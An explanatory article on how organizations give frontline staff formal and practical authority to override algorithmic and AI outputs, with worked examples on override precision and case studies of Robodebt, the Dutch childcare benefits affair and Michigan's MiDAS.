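# Organizational authority to override AI outputs in frontline work

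## What it means to override an AI output

Many organizations now give their frontline staff, the people who apply decisions to individual cases, AI outputs to work from. An AI output is any score, alert, match, recommendation or proposed action from a software system, whether the system runs on fixed rules, statistics or a language model. Caseworkers, police officers, nurses, doctors and content moderators all work with such outputs, and most of them are allowed to disagree. How often they do so varies widely. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts in the studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). Spanish police officers kept about 95% of the software's risk scores for victims of domestic violence, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm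 attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Counsellors in Polish job centres changed only 0.58% of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska).

An override is a decision by a person that departs from what an AI output recommends or would do by default. A doctor overrides when she prescribes a drug despite an allergy alert. A flag is an output that marks a person, case, order or post as needing action, and a moderator overrides one when he leaves a flagged post up. An officer who spends an hour on a file and then agrees with the score has used his judgement but has not overridden anything. Staff can also influence an output before the system produces it. The Polish counsellors had to fit people's answers into a fixed grid that had no entry for homelessness, so some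 recorded it as "too much competition" or as a health restriction. Counts of overrides don't include this kind of discretion.

### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is permission to override an AI output, written in law, policy or a job description. Practical authority is that permission plus the information, time, skill and protection from penalty needed to use it.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and proposes one. The superior may overrule any proposal, but she learns what the projects are worth only with probability E, which rises with her effort. When she knows, she picks the project she prefers. When she doesn't, she approves the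 subordinate's proposal, because a project picked blindly would probably turn out worse. She therefore always has formal authority but exercises real authority only with probability E. A superior with too many decisions to make has little time to learn about each, so E falls and she approves many poor projects.

A caseworker with a score on the screen is in roughly the superior's position, and the software is in the subordinate's. The parallel is loose, since software has no career to advance, but in both cases approving without looking can be a sensible response to knowing too little. A manager who wants the caseworker to override more often has to raise E, and reminding the caseworker of the right to override will not do that.

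A worker can have some of the ingredients of practical authority and lack others. Information means knowing enough about the case, the software and the likely effects of stepping in. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this epistemic access, and adds that the person needs to know only enough to reduce the risk at hand. Time can also be missing. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes content moderators who must judge a flagged post within seconds. It also gives an example of missing skill, in which police officers and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret the scores of a tool that predicts severe partner violence. The same briefing notes that staff may hold back from an override because they fear being penalized if the output later proves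 right.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power rules out what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody takes account of what the person does. Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive during a dull task. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. Practical authority does not include this last condition. A clerk can have ample time and protection and use them to clear the queue, so practical authority makes good overrides possible but does not guarantee them.

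Earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on automation, according to *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres. Its findings point to policy, organization, professional standing and technology as well.

### How organizations design the right to override

In the simplest design, free choice, staff see the output and then decide, with no answer filled in for them. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a tool called HART this way from 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers chose between custody and rehabilitation. According to the European Union briefing, they still frequently followed the output.

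More often the output takes effect unless someone acts. In the Polish job centres, the automatic profile stood unless a counsellor changed it. To do so, the counsellor had to type a justification while the screen displayed a warning that the system registers every change. The justification and the logging leave the counsellor's formal authority intact, but they make an override slower and more visible than agreement.

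When an override needs a supervisor's sign-off, the final decision moves from the worker to the supervisor. In a benefits office, for instance, a clerk might propose releasing a payment that fraud software has stopped, but the money goes out only if a team leader approves. The team leader may catch bad overrides. But if she has forty such requests waiting, she may be too busy to check each one carefully, like the overloaded superior Aghion and Tirole describe.

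A one-way override lets staff change an output in only one direction. The standard example is VioGén, the Spanish police system. AlgorithmWatch and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) both describe a power to increase its risk score, and neither mentions a power to lower it.

Organizations can also limit the number of overrides. A lender might allow each loan officer to override the credit score in at most five of every hundred applications. This gives the officer a reason to save her overrides for the clearest errors, but it also prevents her from correcting a sixth clear error.

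Some designs restrict which options a person can choose. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a statistical method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it holds several, a person must choose from among them. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate, which suggests that more freedom to override does not always improve results. Hard-stop alerts in hospital software are among the most restrictive designs, because the prescriber cannot simply dismiss them.

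### Override rate and override precision

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that staff override. It doesn't measure whether they were right to do so. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, one found that prescribers overrode 82% of drug-allergy alerts and that reviewers judged 96.5% of those overrides appropriate. Another found a similar override rate of 78% for kidney-related dosing alerts, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate.

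Such cases differ in override precision, the share of overrides that replaced a wrong output with a right decision. Suppose a tool chooses between two options in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Staff override 60 outputs, of which 40 were wrong. Since there are only two options, each of those 40 overrides corrects an error, and each of the other 20 turns a right output into a wrong decision. Errors fall from 100 to 100 − 40 + 20 = 80. The override rate is 6% and the precision is 40/60, or about 67%. The table keeps the tool the same and varies only how well staff choose which outputs to override.

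| Staff | Overrides | Wrong outputs among them | Override precision | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Skilled | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80 |
| Less skilled | 60 | 20 | 33% | 120 |
| Choose at random | 60 | 6 | 10% | 148 |

Two of the last three groups do harm, but all three have the same override rate, so a manager who watched only the rate could not tell them apart.

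The point at which overriding starts to help depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the precision, c_fixed the cost of an error that an override removes, and c_new the cost of an error that an override introduces. An average override then saves p × c_fixed and adds (1 − p) × c_new. It helps when the saving is larger:

p × c_fixed > (1 − p) × c_new

Moving the terms in p to one side gives the rule:

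p > c_new / (c_new + c_fixed)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the bar is one half, which the skilled staff clear and the less skilled do not. Unequal harms can move it a long way. Suppose leaving a person in danger without protection is nine times as harmful as protecting someone who was safe. An officer who raises a score then needs to be right in only 1/10 of his overrides, because each correct one prevents the more harmful error and each mistaken one introduces the less harmful error. For an officer who lowers a score, the bar is 9/10. This is probably the best argument for a one-way override that only lets officers raise scores, at least where protection is not so scarce that one needless patrol takes another away from someone who needs it.

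The effect of overrides also depends on the tool's accuracy. The skilled staff in the example caught 40% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly rejected about 2% of the right ones. If they override at the same rates with a better tool that is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, they catch 4 errors and reject about 22 right outputs. Precision drops to roughly 15%, and errors rise from 10 to 28. Their judgement is no worse, but there are far fewer errors to find among far more right outputs. A team whose overrides reduced errors with last year's software may therefore increase them with this year's.

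The rule covers only a choice between two options. VioGén had five risk levels, and with more than two options an override can replace one wrong answer with another. The rule also describes an average, so overrides with a precision above the bar can include a group well below it, and it leaves out the time that checking takes. The largest difficulty is measuring p, which requires knowing the right answer. If an officer raises a score, the police add patrols and no attack follows, either the officer was mistaken or the patrols worked, and the record rarely shows which. The medication studies instead have pharmacists or doctors review the charts and judge whether the overrides were appropriate, which only approximates precision.

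### Automation bias and the dismissal of good advice

One way staff can go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The European Union briefing describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect, even among experienced radiologists.

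The words "other available evidence" limit automation bias to cases where a person follows a wrong output despite signs that it is wrong. Accepting a correct output is not bias, however quickly a person does it. A person who accepts a wrong output with no available evidence against it is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, and is not showing bias either. A 95% acceptance rate therefore cannot establish automation bias by itself. That requires evidence that staff had warning signs in front of them, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* makes that stronger claim about the Spanish police.

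The opposite error is dismissing good advice, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. Sterz and colleagues trace it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. Alert fatigue, the reduced attention caused by too many unimportant alerts, can produce the same result without any distrust. A doctor who has dismissed thirty useless warnings may also dismiss the next one, even if it is useful.

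In the worked example, the skilled staff made both errors. They let 60 wrong outputs through and rejected 20 right ones, so one team can be too trusting and too dismissive in the same week. Reducing one error can increase the other. Staff who are told to be more sceptical will catch some of the 60 wrong outputs, but they will also reject more right ones unless the advice helps them see which outputs to doubt.

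### Three views on who should override

One view holds that frontline staff need a protected right to override AI outputs because they meet the person or patient and learn things that never reach the software. On this view, low override rates in job centres and police stations are a sign that staff lack the authority to override in practice.

Others think that overrides should be rare and checked. Organizations often adopt software because they expect it to outperform human experts, and Sterz and colleagues note the irony of then appointing those same experts to oversee it. If the software is better on average, most overrides will be mistakes, so each one should require a justification.

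The remaining view is that the organization, not the individual, must catch errors. Its supporters doubt that a person working through case after case can be the main safeguard, whatever rights she has. The policy researcher Ben Green, whose critique Sterz and colleagues summarize, wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a given system before anyone relies on them to do so.

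The disagreement is largely about facts. One question is whether staff can tell wrong outputs from right ones often enough to reach the required precision. Another is why staff in some workplaces so rarely override, which matters because a manager can change targets, blame and workload more easily than the limits of human judgement. The case for a protected right depends on training and law being able to turn formal authority into practical authority, and critics doubt that either can. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions toward a goal, raise a further difficulty for all three views, because the software may already have acted on an output by the time a person looks at it.

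## The view that frontline staff need a protected right to override

People who want a protected right to override usually start from an argument that the American political scientist Michael Lipsky made in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Lipsky argued that the decisions these workers make in individual cases add up to the policy that the public receives. For example, a parliament can vote for a benefit for people who are unable to work, but a frontline worker then has to decide whether a particular man with a bad back is unable to work.

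Lipsky thought that no organization could remove this discretion. The people who write rules cannot foresee every case, and many cases call for a judgement about a person. A benefits officer may have to work out whether a claimant who contradicts herself is lying, frightened or confused, which he cannot look up in a manual.

Software has the same trouble with unforeseen cases. Programmers write rules in advance, and statistical models carry over patterns from the past, so an unusual case can produce a wrong output without warning. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computerization moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who turn a law into code, whose choices then apply to every claimant at once. Supporters of a protected right conclude that somebody who deals with the claimant must be able to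 override those choices where they don't fit.

Lipsky described frontline staff with too many clients and too little time, who ration their attention, favour the clients most likely to succeed and fall back on stereotypes. His book gives stronger support to the claim that discretion is unavoidable than to the claim that staff use it well.

Professional bodies also argue from responsibility. A nurse or doctor can lose her licence over a decision about a patient, whatever the software recommended. The American Nurses Association's code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their own practice. It seems unfair to make a person answer for a decision she had no power to refuse, and nurses' organizations have based demands about hospital software on this argument. It covers fewer people than Lipsky's argument, since most benefits officers hold no licence.

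Supporters use "protected right" to mean practical authority, including the power to stop an output from taking effect, with legal protection from retaliation if necessary. Their strongest evidence comes from welfare scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, where governments wrongly pursued thousands of people for money or accused them of fraud.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover alleged overpayments of welfare benefits. The government piloted it in 2015 and abandoned its central method in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) contains the overview of the inquiry's findings.

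Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already compared the incomes claimants declared with those employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers then reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. The department could demand money only after that.

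Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the checking. When the two incomes differed, the person got a letter with instructions to go online and explain. If she did not reply, could not prove her case or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. Wherever the average exceeded what she could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. It then raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

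An invented example shows what goes wrong. A student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses the job and, for the remaining 13 fortnights, claims benefits and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports the A$26,000 against the whole year, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. The software then calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 in each fortnight on benefits:

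13 × A$400 = A$5,200

She owes nothing, but with the penalty her bill would come to A$5,720. Errors of this kind don't cancel out across claimants, because people claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, and a yearly average overstates their income in those fortnights.

Australian law set benefits by what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average did not prove fortnightly earnings without other evidence of steady pay. The department had good reason to doubt the method from the start, because its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Some differences may have been small, so the figure is not the share of people who owed nothing.

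From July 2015, while the online platform was still under development, staff processed cases by hand. They followed the same logic, relying on the employer's figure when a person did not respond. Staff were therefore handling the files themselves when Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, first objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes what Taylor wrote in early 2016 to her supervisor and an internal help desk, that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor then took her concerns to her director, but the department went ahead.

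The online system went live in July 2016 and removed most of the remaining human contact. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. In September the department went from a limited release to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed. Barnold Law (2022) quotes an inquiry text on the case of a client with an acquired brain injury, in which employees could not override the automated processes.

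That same January Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, emailed staff to say that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was false and replied that Campbell was being misled. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor then met senior officials, who assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, in part by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints (The New Daily, 2024).

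Supporters of a protected right see Taylor's case as close to a perfect example. She had years of experience, knew the old procedure and could see the evidence in her files, which is nearly everything a good override requires, but she did not have the power to stop a debt.

Other frontline staff told the Commission that they and their managers had known the debts were illegal, but they spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions, according to Johnson (2023). The national secretary of their union told The Canberra Times that people who raised concerns met with silence and sometimes threats. The Commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence spoke for everyone.

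In early 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, put staff back into the process by requiring them to complete a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Between 2017 and 2020 the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts, depending on the year. The new step probably achieved so little because it gave staff no authority to reject the method.

The scheme ended only after two claimants, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings, but the Commission estimated in 2023 that the scheme had a net cost of about A$565 million.

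The government settled a class action in November 2020, and in June 2026 a court approved another settlement, the largest in any Australian class action. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

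### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare. It used a risk classification model to decide which applications to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored the risk that each application was inaccurate. It learned from earlier cases and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

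An official then had to review the high-scoring files by hand, but got no explanation of the scores. She could ask a parent for contracts and receipts and conclude that everything was in order, but she could not test the suspicion that had prompted the review. If she found nothing wrong, she could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or she had missed something. She had formal authority over the decision but lacked the information to use it with any confidence.

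If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 would owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

Parents were also accused for reasons other than the model's output. Officials singled out about 11,000 parents for extra checks because they held dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). In other cases, officials stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency.

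Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, examined one of those group cases in 2017. She concluded in a memo that stopping the benefits had been illegal and that some of the parents should receive compensation. Officials discussed the memo and then buried it. It became public only in 2020, after members of parliament asked questions. Investigators later traced its path through the Finance Ministry in a timeline published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publication service. The case is good evidence that organizations ignore staff who object. It is much weaker evidence about overriding software, because the memo dealt with a decision that people had made without the risk model.

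The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report on the affair, found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned a month later. A second inquiry examined how the affair could have happened and published its findings as the House's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to people and law". It found that cabinet and parliament had failed citizens, agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

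The compensation scheme has since made the opposite mistake of being too generous. Despite warnings from officials, the Finance Ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which relies on reporting by the newspaper NRC. That comes to at least €600 million. If the reporting is right, officials could again see that the ministry was getting cases wrong but could do little about it.

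### Michigan's MiDAS

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment agency was deep in debt, owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically.

A federal appeals court summarized the process, as claimants described it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS compared a claimant's records with information from employers. It could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year, and so record income in weeks when the person had none. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which someone who had stopped claiming might never open. If the claimant didn't respond within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding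 of fraud.

Employees had no chance to override these findings, which went out before any employee saw the case. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human check the computer's conclusions and had then imposed large penalties automatically. The system also reviewed six years of old claims.

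That left the accused to object for themselves, and many missed the deadline to appeal because, as the state's auditor found in 2016, the agency had failed to give them proper notice of the accusations. When claimants did appeal, reviewers confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so that figure on its own probably exaggerates how often MiDAS was wrong.

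The state's own review did not depend on who chose to appeal, and its result was just as bad. By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. At that point the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, about two in every five accusations, and a lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals.

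The agency settled one lawsuit in 2017. In another, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the people wrongly accused could claim money from the state, and the attorney general then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. About 40,000 people had been accused, but only about 8,100 were listed as eligible, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015. Divided equally among those eligible, the $20 million comes to about $2,500 each before lawyers' fees.

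### What a refusal could have changed

All three governments harmed people whom an attentive official might have spared. But a right to override might not have prevented the scandals, because much of the damage came from laws, budgets and decisions made far above the front line.

MiDAS is the case where a clerk's refusal would have helped most. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two databases is poor evidence of intent, so a clerk who read the file would often have had good grounds to stop the accusation. In fact she would hardly have needed to read it. If 93% of the findings were wrong, a clerk who rejected every one would have had an override precision of 93%. By the rule for when overriding helps, that reduces harm unless letting off one real fraudster is more than about 13 times as bad as accusing one innocent person:

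0.93 / 0.07 ≈ 13.3

Someone needs to switch off a tool as bad as MiDAS, and that does not require fine judgement by hundreds of clerks. The case is strong evidence against taking people out of fraud decisions, but weaker evidence that individual discretion is the best way to bring them back.

Robodebt's averaging of income without other evidence was unlawful, so an officer who refused to apply it would have had the law on her side. But officers would not have had time to examine most of the system's outputs, because the department sent as many letters in a week as they used to review in a year. And in the 2015 pilot about 60% of people did not respond, so an officer would often have had no payslips to compare with the average.

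The government could not simply have hired more officers either, because the savings depended on not needing them. The proposal to Cabinet put gross savings at A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. Every hour an officer spent telephoning employers would have reduced that sum. A real right to override, with the time to use it, would have made the scheme much less attractive to the ministers who approved it, which supporters of such a right might well count in its favour.

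Robodebt is also close to a test of what overrides achieve, because members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, did have the power to reverse its debts. They set aside a number of them because averaging could not prove what a person had earned. One decision, in March 2017, found the practice unlawful, and the department did not appeal. It did what the tribunal directed in each case but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after the March 2017 decision.

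The tribunal's members had firmer legal authority than any protected right would give a clerk, and no manager in the department could punish them. Their decisions helped only the people who appealed. A clerk's overrides might have spared more people, since she could have acted before the department issued the debt. But there is little reason to think her overrides would have changed the method any sooner.

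The Dutch case gives the least support to a right to override. An official could perhaps have rejected a weak suspicion. But once a parent had failed to document her share, asking for €300 instead of €10,000 would have meant defying a rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld at the time. The demand for €10,000 was cruel but legally correct, so a right to correct wrong outputs would not have covered it. Even if one official had defied the rule, a parent whose file went to a stricter colleague would still have owed the full amount.

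Newer systems raise the same difficulty. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that a Dutch city uses to assess eligibility for welfare. The software applies the written law as a set of rules, legal experts check the translation, and caseworkers keep discretion over the final decision. A caseworker can notice that the facts in a file are wrong, but she cannot change a harsh law that the software applies correctly. The study drew on eight people from the city's staff, ombudsman offices and civil society groups. The staff were mainly people who govern or manage the software, so the study cannot show how caseworkers use their discretion in practice.

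Another objection is that staff may share the suspicion behind the system. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reported that Reinier van Zutphen, the Dutch National Ombudsman, told parliament that the government "applies the word fraud to anyone who makes a misstep". In Australia, the idea for Robodebt came from public servants in the department's compliance branch. Inquiries hear more from staff who objected than from colleagues who thought the claimants deserved their treatment, and nobody knows how many of Taylor's colleagues would have stopped a debt if they could.

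A general right to override the software would let staff stop an accusation, but it would also let a suspicious official open an investigation that the software had not recommended. A one-way override would only let staff stop accusations. This seems the better design for fraud systems, at least where a false accusation does more harm than a missed overpayment. However, it would not help when an official sees no reason to stop a false accusation.

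Professional responsibility also proved a weak safeguard. A licence may give a person a reason to object, but it does not oblige anyone to act on the objection. Government lawyers have duties of independence that compliance officers lack, and in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In 2017, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating, one of them wrote new advice defending the practice as a last resort. The Commission was satisfied that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials neither had it finalized nor acted on it.

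None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would give a frontline officer the power to refuse an automated decision. The Commission instead recommended that the agency genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs a programme, and that managers review and respond to their feedback. It also wanted senior executives to spend time in frontline roles, and proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Holmes had heard Taylor's evidence, and her recommendations mostly concern how Taylor's superiors should have responded to it.

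### Refusals as a way to learn that a rule is wrong

Supporters of a protected right have a good reply to much of this. Critics treat an override as a fix for one case, but a large number of overrides can also show that the rule itself is wrong.

Suppose 200 officers each handle 50 files a month, or 10,000 in all. If they refuse 200 outputs for scattered reasons, their managers learn little. If they refuse 3,000 and record in 2,500 of those cases that payslips contradict the average, their managers know within a month that the rule is failing and roughly why. Those records would be much harder for a busy executive to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee than emails, which were all Taylor could send.

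Refusals are also harder to ignore than complaints because they stop something from happening. The debts kept going out while Taylor was warning her managers, so ignoring her had no immediate consequences for the department. If she and her colleagues could have held the debts back, the expected savings would have started to disappear, and someone senior would have had to ask why. A manager who still wanted the debts to go out would have had to order it, preferably in writing, and would have been responsible for the order. This is probably the best argument for giving staff a power to refuse as well as a channel for feedback.

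Still, the managers of Robodebt already had the 2014 analysis, the legal warnings and the tribunal's decisions. Someone stopped a briefing on the disappointing pilot from reaching Campbell in writing, and Campbell decided that the consultancy PwC should not finalize and deliver a critical report. People who could block a briefing and a report could also have blocked a monthly count of refusals, so the count would need to go to someone outside the programme, such as the audit body that the Commission proposed.

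A surge in refusals can also mean that officers dislike a lawful policy. To find out, someone has to re-examine a sample of the refused files and check whether the error came from the rule or the officers.

Staff's ability to refuse also depends on what they can see. MiDAS issued its automatic findings without showing them to any staff, and the Dutch officials could not have recorded what was wrong with a score that came without reasons. Where refusing is slow or risky, managers can learn very little from a lack of refusals. The tiny override rate in the Polish job centres might mean that the profiles were accurate, or that the counsellors had learned that overriding them was not worth the effort.

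## The view that overrides should be rare and checked

The case for keeping overrides rare predates AI software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. An expert can read the file and form a judgement, which Meehl called clinical prediction, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula, which gives the same answer whoever applies it. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole and which students would do well at college. The formula did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them.

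William Grove, David Zald and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and also found that formulas did better, with about 10% more accuracy on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Formulas kept their advantage regardless of the experts' experience. The experts did relatively worse when the material included interviews, which counts against the view that frontline staff judge better because they meet the person.

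Most of those studies compared an expert with a formula, but a judge or caseworker today usually sees the formula's answer and departs from it only sometimes. In principle she could do better than either alone by accepting the formula's answer in ordinary cases and stepping in when she knows something it leaves out.

### When an exception is justified

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. He imagined one that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

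The broken leg is a good reason for an exception because anyone can verify it, the formula omits it, and it nearly settles the question by itself. In a police station, a close equivalent would be a risk score calculated from another man's criminal record. A defendant's apparent remorse would not be equivalent, even though the formula omits it too, because nobody can verify it and it settles very little. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a paper on rules and discretion in courts, describes a similar power to override when errors in the data or unusual facts make the algorithm unreliable.

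People see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of cases, and a clinician overrides it in 60 cases out of 1,000. Ten are real broken legs, and he corrects all ten. In the other 50 he follows a hunch unrelated to the truth. The formula was right in about 40 of those, so he spoils 40 predictions and fixes 10 by luck. Overall he removes 20 errors and adds 40. His override precision is 33%, even though he spotted every real broken leg, and he will probably remember those better than the predictions he spoiled.

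### What happens when managers and judges overrule a score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) looked for this pattern at 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to call-centre work or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers were free to ignore the rating. After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions their applicant pool allowed.

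The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Half of those whose employment had ended left within 99 days, and the firms spent the first weeks on paid training. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if they made exceptions only when they knew better. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about six days for a typical worker. Exceptions also removed much of the test's benefit. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation higher.

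The study did not randomly assign how often managers made exceptions, so other differences between managers could explain part of this result. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same result in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. They also checked whether exceptions brought in workers who left sooner but worked faster, and found no sign of this in output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires.

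The evidence from bail courts is more damaging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases in which 62 judges decided whether to release people awaiting trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the law there, judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A simple tool adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended release far more often, judges still detained slightly more people against its advice than they released.

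A judge can override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she ranks defendants' risk the same way. To separate leniency from skill, the economists compared each judge's results with those the tool would have had if it released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them get into trouble, but only 12 of the 80 with the lowest scores would have, her picks were worse than the tool's.

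By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average their choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, which means the defendants they detained were on average safer than those they released. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The remaining 10% beat the tool.

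### Outcomes that nobody sees

These comparisons depend on knowing what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. A man in jail can't miss a court date or commit a burglary, so the court can't find out whether detaining him was a mistake, as it can with a defendant it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

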